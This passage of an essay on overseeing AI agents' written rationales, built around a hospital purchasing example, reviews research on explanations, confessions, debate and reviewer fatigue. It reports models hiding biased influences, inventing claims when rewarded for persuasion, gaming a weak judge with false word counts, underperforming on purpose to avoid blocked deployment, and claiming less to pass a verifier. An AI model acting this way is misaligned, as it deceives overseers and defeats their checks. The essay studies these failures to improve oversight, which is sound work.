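Developers also train models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring ones more common. The scores often come from a reward model, which stands in for human judges. Suppose reviewers give 8 out of 10 to a rationale that cites price and the security standard, and 2 to one admitting that the agent was influenced by Alder coming first in the list. The agent can get the 8 either by ignoring the order of the list or by not mentioning its influence. The reviewers can't tell which it has done, so an agent that ignores the order scores no higher than one that hides its influence.

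In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) produced this effect with Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the model had to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun, without relying on stereotypes about jobs such as toolmaker. When the researchers had it write 16 answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest, stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, but admissions of relying on the job rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

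Training the model on the reward model's preferences raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. An explanation counted as unfaithful if the model chose the stereotypical pronoun, would have chosen the other one without the job title, and didn't acknowledge the title's influence. With a different reward model the share hardly changed, so the effect depends on what the reward model scores highly.

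To remove the incentive, Ferreira and colleagues ran each question again with the word "person" in place of the job. If the answer changed, they added a sentence admitting the bias to the original response before giving it to the reward model. Training on these scores cut unfaithful explanations from 20.8% to 10.7%. Across this task and one with mathematics problems, the method reduced them in 14 of 16 comparisons. The hospital could do the same for list order by swapping the offers, but it can only remove influences it already suspects. Howe and Carroll cite earlier research that found penalising a model for untrustworthy reasoning can teach it to disguise that reasoning while keeping the behaviour.

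The incentive to mislead is even stronger when a model is rewarded only for convincing the reader. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor was rewarded for how much that likelihood rose over three exchanges, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count invented claims. Against a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

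Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger increases in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favour them. Some of the invented claims seem to have been mistakes, because the models also got worse at recognising their own false claims during training. The best balance between persuasion and honesty came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, training on some honest examples and a penalty for misconduct.

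The penalty was practical because a judge could check each claim against the list of evidence. A developer could similarly penalise the hospital's agent for giving the wrong date for Alder's audit, but no document in the file can confirm or refute the claim that "price decided it".

### Rewarding honesty separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that separates the reward for a good answer from the reward for an honest report about it. After answering, the model is prompted to write a "confession" in which it lists the instructions and aims its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it did so, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness. Admitting to cheating can raise this score and does not affect the reward for the answer.

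The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, confessions made up 25% of the training and used separate examples.

The hospital's agent might confess that it was told to put security first, that buying from Alder arguably went against that instruction, and that it valued $11,000 more than a newer audit. The last admission is close to a rationale for a tradeoff. But OpenAI's main results are about whether a model admits to breaking instructions, which is easier to score than whether it describes a judgement call correctly.

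In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If the model had misbehaved half the time, it would have concealed about 9% of its misbehaviour, but if it had misbehaved a tenth of the time, it would have concealed 44%. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact:

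| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to only 95.3%, so anything calculated from them is approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but more than a fifth of its confessions were false alarms. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations and less than half the time in the other.

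A model could in principle learn to fool the judge of its confessions as well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing honestly will usually be easier than fooling the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating is more likely to earn a reward. When the model has to confess, a denial might again fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can prove that it cheated by showing how, so an admission should succeed more often than a denial.

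OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences of a different length, and the judge accepted the false counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more honest during training, until they disclosed nearly all its failures.

The argument depends on the model being able to offer proof and the judge having some chance of catching a lie. An agent that never opened Birch's offer can point to the log, but one that picked Alder because it came first has no similar evidence. If the judge is unlikely to notice, the agent loses nothing by leaving that reason out. This concern fits a comparison by Barak and colleagues, in which a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an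 answer. They also warn that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask it without mentioning what nobody thought to ask about.

In one evaluation, the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because a score above 50% would have stopped its deployment. Confession training seemed to worsen the results of this test. In most of the failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but omitted the reason a rationale is supposed to supply, which was that it wanted to stay under the limit.

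Confessions could also fail to reveal motivated reasoning. OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, it was nearly always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent that has convinced itself that a three-year-old audit satisfies "put security first" could sincerely report that it followed its instructions.

Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, so a developer may want to use them to train the misbehaviour away. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this could make confessions useless, because it would favour models that misbehave and lie about it as well as models that behave. The hospital can safely cancel an order after reading a confession, but if the developer then penalises the agent for that order in training, the agent again has an incentive not to confess.

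## What a rationale does to the reviewer

The reviewer's job is easy when an agent admits that it ignored its instructions, but most rationales contain no such admission. The hospital's manager reads that Alder meets the security standard and saves $11,000, and has to decide whether to approve the order. Such a rationale improves oversight only if managers who read it stop more bad orders than managers who don't, without also stopping many good ones.

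### Telling good orders from bad ones

Separation is the percentage of good recommendations the reviewer accepts minus the percentage of bad ones the reviewer accepts. It is a better measure of a review process than how often the reviewer agrees with the agent or how many decisions turn out right, both of which can mislead. A perfect reviewer scores 100 points, while one who accepts everything or tosses a coin scores 0.

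Suppose a manager reviews 100 orders without rationales, then 100 similar orders with them. Each batch contains 80 good orders and 20 bad ones:

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Good orders approved | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Bad orders approved | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Separation | 30 points | 30 points |
| Correct decisions | 68 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

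The rationales make the manager 15 points more likely to approve an order, whether it is good or bad. Correct decisions rise from 68 to 77 only because most of the orders are good, so a more lenient manager is right more often. The manager also approves three more bad orders. Approving every order unread would have produced 80 correct decisions.

### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 1,626 people who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and displayed its confidence. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or an argument of one or two sentences for the logic questions.

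Earlier studies often used an AI much more accurate than the participants, so participants could improve just by deferring to it. Bansal and colleagues chose questions that the AI and unaided people answered about equally well, which gave each a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

The AI's advice helped. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, so on the beer reviews and logic questions they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes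 there without help.

The logic questions are the closest of the three to a written rationale. The researchers prepared a plausible argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. A reviewer may face the same problem when an agent can argue well for either supplier.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written by language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions after seeing an answer from an invented model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The last column here follows from the agreement rates:

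| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Some of the separations are negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Separation therefore improved a little, whereas it stayed flat in the invented example, but Kim and colleagues did not report the difference between the two increases as significant. Even with explanations, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

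Participants rated how well Theta justified its answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and those of wrong answers 5.51. People were more confident in their final answer after reading an explanation, even if Theta was wrong. Participants in the spreadsheet study felt that explanations made an agent's work easier to verify, but that feeling is poor evidence that they would catch more mistakes.

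Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, compared with 28% when it included one. Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum that questions the actor, and a rationale that looks good may leave the forum not wanting to ask anything.

### Giving the reader something to check

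Unlike explanations, sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding sources to an explanation also helped, mainly by reducing agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. For the hospital, this favours a rationale that links to Alder's audit certificate over one that only describes it.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered them. Although the sources were mostly accurate, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24% for those who didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

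Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make it about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. But only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, and those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. A reviewer can't count on an agent to make its mistakes this visible, especially as models get better at writing consistent prose.

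A reader can also check past cases. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people guess either someone's profession or whether they earned more than $50,000. The participants made 16 guesses alone, then repeated them with advice from a model that was right on 10. For half of the repeated guesses, they saw how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the model's prediction. For the other half, they saw two similar people, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

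| | Alone | With the contribution of each fact | With two similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% correct | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% correct | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Participants talked through their decisions, which gave the researchers some idea of why the similar cases worked better. If the model had been wrong about both similar cases, participants grew suspicious of its advice and trusted their own judgement more. The feature contributions were harder to dispute. Participants who had been right on their own often gave in to a wrong prediction because they couldn't tell whether, say, the weight the model gave to occupation was reasonable.

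The study was small, most participants knew a lot about machine learning, and Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that faithful rationales would be enough. The contributions were an attempt at a faithful explanation, since they came from a standard method for estimating what moved a model's prediction, but they didn't reliably help. Knowing the real reason for a choice helps only a reviewer who can recognise a bad reason. Anyone would reject "Alder came first in the list", but few managers know whether 0.3 is too low a weight for security.

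Lumbroso takes these three studies together to show that explanations make readers more likely to accept an answer, but don't help them tell right answers from wrong ones unless they include something readers can test. That fits the evidence fairly well, though the studies used questions with known answers. The hospital could show its manager the two most similar past purchases, but it may not know for years whether those purchases were good.

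### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers may also miss mistakes because they never think hard about the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think harder. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the advice.

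When the AI was wrong, people followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it right away and 48% of the time in the slower designs. On these questions, they found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with the slower designs, and 49% with no AI, so the slower designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three slower designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so there is no good evidence that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

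Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56% with immediate advice and 57% with the slower designs. These averages imply that people in the slower designs also rejected slightly more good advice. Separation rose from roughly 8 points to 19, an improvement that the accuracy figures don't show. If approving a bad order harms the hospital ten times as much as refusing a good one, the hospital should readily accept a few more refusals of good orders in return for fewer approvals of bad ones.

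Reviewers may be less happy with the slower designs. People found them more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The slower designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. If the manager has to compare Alder and Birch before seeing the agent's choice, the hospital loses much of the time it hoped to save, so it would probably require this only for large contracts and a random sample of small ones.

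### Hearing the other side

A manager who decides first has to think of the objections to Alder without help. A second model could supply them. In what researchers call debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only their LLM advisers could read. These judges were right 60% of the time without an adviser, 78% with one and 88% with two opposing ones. Letting the judges question the two opposing advisers didn't change the judges' accuracy.

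When the judge was a language model, making a single adviser more persuasive made the judge less accurate, while making two opposing debaters more persuasive made it more accurate. An agent trained to write rationales that reviewers like is in the position of the single adviser.

The result depends on evidence the judge can trust. Advisers could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell.

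*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about which people already had opinions. People with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged whether statements about the disease were true, in 448 sessions with two debating advisers and 448 with a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was large for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for sceptics.

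When a single adviser argued for the truth to someone who had started out wrong, it persuaded them 75% of the time. It still succeeded about half the time when it argued for a falsehood to someone who had started out right. Among people with mainstream views, a single adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

In the newest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't raise it. People who had read both sides still made many mistakes, scoring only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's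 answers, with more weight on the confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate with each other afterwards didn't improve accuracy further.

Language models made less reliable judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but in most settings it gave no comparable gain, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. If the hospital uses a small model to review its agent, adding an opposing argument could make the reviews worse. Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier work also reports that debate doesn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone when the advisers have no information the judge lacks.

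Comparing debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time also makes debate look better than it should, since the hospital probably wouldn't keep an agent that inaccurate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic error rate. Their 192 participants discussed hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them, and the participants knew it was right most of the time. Half of them first read arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

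Bansal and colleagues had found a similar tradeoff when they explained the two most likely answers instead of one. People followed bad advice less but also benefited less from good advice. Explaining both answers only when the AI was unsure didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

For a tradeoff, an opposing adviser would probably help most with the facts. An adviser arguing for Birch would mention that Alder's last audit was three years ago, which the agent's rationale left out, and the manager could confirm the date. The advisers might then agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a newer audit is worth $11,000. No experiment on questions with known answers can show which adviser the manager should believe, but the manager would at least know what they disagree about.

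### Approving all day

Participants in these experiments judged anywhere from a few cases to a few dozen, and many earned bonuses for accuracy. But someone supervising an agent may face approval requests all day. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission requests.

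That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests are fine. A careful reviewer who refuses all five bad requests and two good ones accepts 93, and so does someone who refuses seven at random. To tell them apart, we would need to know what share of the bad requests each one accepts.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents for work, most of them every day. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent had finished, by restricting what it could do, working out a plan with it, and watching it run. When they reviewed the result, they found the agent's code hard to read, so they took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

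*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses these interviews and reports that the developers also took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A reviewer may be tempted to take the same shortcut with a written rationale, because it is much quicker to read that the agent compared both suppliers' security than to open the two audits.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company, and the interviews couldn't measure how many mistakes the shortcuts let through. But the developers were experienced and knew that agents make errors, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect others to struggle more. A hospital manager reviewing storage contracts between meetings, for example, has no test suite to rely on.

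Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. A person who mostly approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing that work, and so becomes less able to judge it. They draw on research on automation going back to 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They also warn of a feedback loop, since training agents on careless approvals would reward bad work. Their paper doesn't test these claims, but it's plausible that lack of practice would weaken judgment in purchasing too. A manager who hasn't compared security audits in a year will find it harder to notice when the agent compares them badly.

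Rationales add to the reviewer's work. If an agent places 120 orders a day and each rationale takes two minutes to read and check, checking them all properly takes four hours a day. A manager with one hour will skim, and the skimmed rationales may do little except make the orders look well considered. This is another reason to ask for a rationale only when the criteria conflict, and to have someone check each one properly.

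Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important moments. The pauses resemble Buçinca and colleagues' slower designs, which reduced overreliance. But participants in that experiment answered only 26 questions, so it can't show whether pauses still work once a manager has reviewed a thousand orders and learned to wait without thinking.

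### Hiding the agent's prose

The opposite approach is to keep the agent's reasons away from the reviewer. Anthropic uses a separate model to approve or block Claude Code's actions, and hides the agent's prose from that model so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. On a test of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised, the approving model did worse when it also saw the agent's prose and tool results.

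This agrees with Howe and Carroll's finding that motivated reasoning can persuade a small reviewing model. But Anthropic's comparison added the prose and the tool results at the same time, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the prose. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record may also be easier to read.

The approving model also has a narrower question to answer than the hospital's manager. It only has to judge whether the user authorised an action, which depends mostly on what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, and it can see both. To judge whether Alder was a sensible choice, the manager needs to know what the agent found out along the way. Perhaps Birch couldn't restore data as fast as the hospital needs, or perhaps the agent never asked how fast it could. The order for $41,000 of storage looks the same either way. A rationale that mentions Birch's recovery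 times gives the manager a specific claim to check, about an issue the manager might otherwise not know existed.

By the time someone audits the purchase six months later, the order has gone out, so a persuasive rationale can no longer get it approved. The auditor has time to compare the rationale with the log and with the agent's other purchases, and can look for what it leaves out. GAO could notice the bidder missing from the Federal Election Commission's comparison only because somebody had written the comparison down.

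The hospital could show the manager the rationale last. The manager would first look at the two offers and the log, note a preference, and then read why the agent chose Alder. Buçinca and colleagues' results give some reason to expect fewer bad approvals this way than from showing everything at once, though they tested it with pictures of food.

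## How to make a rationale testable

A manager who reads the rationale last still needs something in it to check. In October 2026, Lumbroso proposed that every consequential choice in work handed to an agent should come with at least the condition that would have reversed it, in a form a third party can test. For the storage contract, such a reversal condition might be "Birch would have won at $48,000 a year or less".

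Anyone who picks Alder for a reason is relying on something that could have been different. If the agent's record contains no reversal condition, and a reader can't infer one from the reasons given, the agent may have followed a default without a reason of its own, or it may have had a reason it didn't disclose. An agent seeking approval may invent a condition to make its rationale sound plausible. Even an invented condition is more useful than none, because a tester can check whether the agent's choice depends on it.

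### The five-part record

A tester also has to know what the agent was choosing between, and why. Lumbroso therefore recommends a record with five parts. For the storage purchase, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Alder at $41,000, last audited three years ago; Birch at $52,000, audited this spring |
| Recommendation | Alder, chosen by the purchasing agent |
| Rationale | Both meet the minimum security standard, and Alder costs $11,000 less |
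| Confidence | Medium, because nobody has asked Alder when its next audit is due |
| Falsifier | Birch would win at $48,000 or less, or if the hospital required an audit within the last two years |

The falsifier is the reversal condition, and people and agents easily get it wrong. Lumbroso checked ten falsifiers from real work under this convention, and all ten described the consequences of a reversal instead of what would cause one. The hospital's version would be "if this is wrong, moving the data to Birch will take two weeks". That may be true and worth knowing, but nobody can use it to predict what the agent would do if Birch cut its price. If the effort of setting up with Birch did count against choosing it, the record should say so, and should also say whether the agent would have chosen Birch if setup had taken no effort.

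### Running the test

Lumbroso's test begins with a second reader, a person or a model that took no part in the purchase. This reader gets only the record and a proposed change, such as "Birch now costs $47,000". The reader predicts which supplier the agent would choose and points to whatever in the record supports the prediction. The tester then runs the same model version twice from its original instructions and documents, once unchanged and once with the new price. The tester withholds the record from both runs because the agent could otherwise follow what it had written before.

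The tester should pick the changes after the agent has written the record, and include at least one that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the offers. An agent that always chose Alder would otherwise pass every test in which the reader expected no switch. There are four possible results:

| | Agent switches to Birch | Agent stays with Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Reader expected a switch | The condition has survived one check | The agent may have invented the condition, or had good grounds to ignore it |
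| Reader expected no switch | Something missing from the record may have moved the choice | The choice was as stable as the record implied |

A mismatch doesn't prove that the agent misled anyone. If the reader expected a switch at $47,000 and the agent stayed with Alder, the agent may have invented the price condition. But a manager may also have told the agent during the original purchase to save every dollar it could, and the tester may have left that message out of the rerun. The agent may waver between the suppliers from one run to the next, or its second answer may be better reasoned than the condition it wrote down. The tester can check these possibilities by reading the log, restoring the message and repeating the runs, so Lumbroso wants an investigation before any verdict. Even when the agent's choice matches the prediction, the record may contain false facts about Alder.

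Some results fit none of the four cells. If the reader can't tell from the record what the agent would do, the tester should report that separately, since counting it as "no switch" would reward vague records. The agent may also propose a new option. In Lumbroso's worked example, about how a phone app keeps its users signed in, a stricter security rule should reverse the recommendation, but the model might instead keep its first choice and add the missing check. The hospital's agent could answer a stricter audit rule with "Alder, if it passes an audit by June".

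Lumbroso hasn't run the test on any case, including that example. The paper offers illustrations and no controlled evidence. Three are episodes from Lumbroso's own work with agents, and a skilled user with a capable model might have achieved the same results under any system of records. Another is a public record about a tool that frees disk space. A draft recommended switching off one of the tool's options by default, until a collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off since 2022. The record keeps both the mistake and the correction. This shows how stating a premise lets someone check it, but not that the record caused the check. Lumbroso concedes that establishing whether the records improve oversight would require comparing readers who have them with readers who see only the work and its evidence.

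The prediction experiment by Mayne and colleagues is the closest thing to a trial. In it, a model's explanations made other models somewhat better at predicting its next answer. But the model was explaining yes-or-no answers about short profiles, and the researchers didn't ask it for a reversal condition.

### The test on the two suppliers

"Cost decided it" and "speed decided it" both fitted the choice of Alder when the only evidence was the choice itself. Now lower Alder's speed score from 7 to 6, the same as Birch's, and leave everything else alone:

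| Weights for cost, security and speed | Alder's total before | Alder's total after | Birch's total | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 | Alder |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 | Birch |

A reader told that cost decided the purchase would expect the agent to stay with Alder, while a reader told that speed decided it would expect a switch. Rerunning the agent shows which expectation is right. If the agent switches, Alder needed its one-point lead on speed to win.

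The first change could mislead on its own, so testing a second one is useful. If Alder's speed score goes back to 7 and its cost score drops from 8 to 6.5, the pattern reverses. The first set of weights now favours Birch, by 6.4 to 6.15, and the second still favours Alder, by 6.5 to 6.4.

An agent that really used such weights could state its reversal conditions exactly. Alder can lose as many points on a criterion as its overall lead divided by that criterion's weight. With a lead of 0.5 and a speed weight of 0.2, that is 2.5 points. The same sum gives a price for Birch, if price turns into scores along a straight line, so that $11,000 is worth 3 points:

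| The suppliers tie if | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's speed score falls from 7 to | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Alder's cost score falls from 8 to | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Birch's price falls from $52,000 to about | $48,300 | $44,700 |

The falsifier in the sample record, $48,000, is about right for the first set of weights. The tester should use $47,000 instead, because $48,000 is so close to the tie that an agent might give either answer. At $47,000, an agent using the second set would stay with Alder and fail the test, even if its record looked sensible.

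### Do agents know what would change their choice?

Language models are often wrong about which changes to the facts would reverse their predictions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million. They then asked each model how the facts would have to differ for it to predict the opposite, and checked the answers in fresh conversations.

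The models usually named a change that worked, but it was often far bigger than necessary. Asked what change to a house would reverse its prediction, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often named one that was too small. On a task about people's incomes, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Inconsistent answers don't explain the failures, since 91% of one model's failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. A purchasing agent with the same weakness might write that Birch would win if it were free, which is true but useless, or that it would win at $51,000, when it would still lose at that price.

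*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a test of models' rationales for deciding whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record to remove the obstacles the model had named, then asked again. Across six combinations of model and method, the model changed its decision in 27% to 65% of cases. Telling one system to list everything that would have to change raised its rate only from 49% to 58%. A clinician judged about a fifth of the edits faulty, so some of these rates are too low. But even if none of the faulty edits changed a decision, excluding them would raise the best rate only to about 81%. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and newer ones may do better.

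Training doesn't reliably fix this. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations that experiments had supported. The explanations these models then gave helped weaker readers predict the models' behaviour but misled stronger readers with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

Software can calculate the condition instead. In the clinical trial study, language models translated the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical statements, and a solver then worked out the decision and the smallest change that would reverse it. The condition is guaranteed to be correct if the translation is, but translation errors affected 10 of 363 decisions. A hospital could calculate the condition in a spreadsheet once it had fixed the weights. The agent would still use its judgement to set the scores, so the hospital would have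 to ask why it gave Alder a 5 for security based on a three-year-old audit.

### Fixing the weights before the offers arrive

People shift their criteria to suit a favourite, and committing to criteria in advance made this harder. Agents have a related problem because a list of criteria without weights often doesn't determine a winner. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open models exact results on five criteria and told them to answer "undetermined" whenever the criteria favoured different answers. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. All 577 times a model picked the same answer in both orders, that answer had won on more criteria, although the instructions banned majority voting.

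Models that could reason first almost never broke the rule. But when the instructions left tradeoffs open and GPT-6.1-sol had to judge real text, it favored one side without stating the assumption behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. A better model can follow a rule about tradeoffs, but it can't determine what the hospital would have wanted if the hospital never decided.

Ranges for the weights are enough to start with. Suppose the hospital commits to a cost weight between 0.4 and 0.5 and a security weight between 0.2 and 0.3. Alder ranks first under every permitted set of weights, so the agent can go ahead. If the security weight could be as high as 0.4, Birch ranks first under some permitted sets, and the agent has to either ask or state the extra assumption it made.

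The drawback is that people have to argue about values before anybody knows whether the argument will matter. An offer may still contain something nobody foresaw, such as free data recovery for a year. The hospital then needs a way to change the weights openly, recording the date and who made the change.

Locked weights can also fail to constrain the agent, because it can still adjust the scores. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, Birch wins by 7.2 to 6.3. An agent that favours Alder only has to raise Alder's security score from 5 to 7 for Alder to win by 7.3 to 7.2, and the record will still show that the agent applied the official weights correctly. Scoring the offers in a separate run without access to the weights makes this harder, but takes more compute.

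### Writing the record before the order

Storing the record before the order goes out prevents the agent from replacing its reasons later, as the *Chenery* rule does for government agencies. The delay is small for a storage contract but could matter for an urgent order of blood bags. The agent may still have chosen before writing its reasons, so the timing only helps if someone later tests what it wrote. Lumbroso suggests asking a second reader whether the record contains any reversal condition, which could happen immediately. Nobody has yet worked out what this check would cost.

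The agent also shouldn't be able to try the test before it commits to its rationale. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studied an agent that built prediction models and explained which data each one relied on. A checker removed the data named in a claim, retrained the prediction model and measured whether it got worse. When the agent could run this check before committing to its explanation, 50% of its claims passed on a credit-scoring task, compared with 40% when it couldn't. But on data the agent had not used, its explanations scored only about half as well for faithfulness as those of an agent without access to the check. Part of that drop may come from how the checker scores small models, and the study used one language model and six tasks. Still, the result gives the hospital a reason to seal the record before anyone chooses the changes to test.

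An agent can also pass by claiming less. The checker averaged over claims, so one safe claim could score higher than eight informative ones. The agent never discovered this by itself, even when the checker's score dominated its reward. When told to minimise its claims, however, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six tasks. A purchasing agent could write only "Birch would win if Alder went bankrupt". To prevent this, the hospital could require a condition for every criterion on which the suppliers differ.

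### Comparing similar purchases

Like bias in hiring and sentencing, a preference for well-known suppliers shows up only across many decisions. The hospital can compare past purchases or give the agent invented pairs of offers. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) has a convenient design for such pairs. Models chose between two ways of running an emergency department, one with shorter waits and one with lower costs, and saw every pair in both orders. The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave to waiting time relative to cost, with a separate term for the effect of order.

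Comparison also shows whether an agent applies a written policy consistently. In the clinical trial study, researchers gave the models an explicit policy on missing information. The models' final decisions agreed with that policy only 71% to 81% of the time, even when software had already applied it to each requirement separately. An agent told to treat any audit older than two years as failed might likewise make exceptions without recording them.

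A hospital that buys storage once a year has few real cases to compare and must invent others. The comparison becomes a formality if the agent just adds "consistent with previous purchases" to each record, or if the hospital mistakes consistency for quality. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports on 8,000 runs of four models. On hard tasks, the agent behaved consistently in 61 combinations of task and model, and its answer was wrong in 52 of them.

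### Tying reasons to the log

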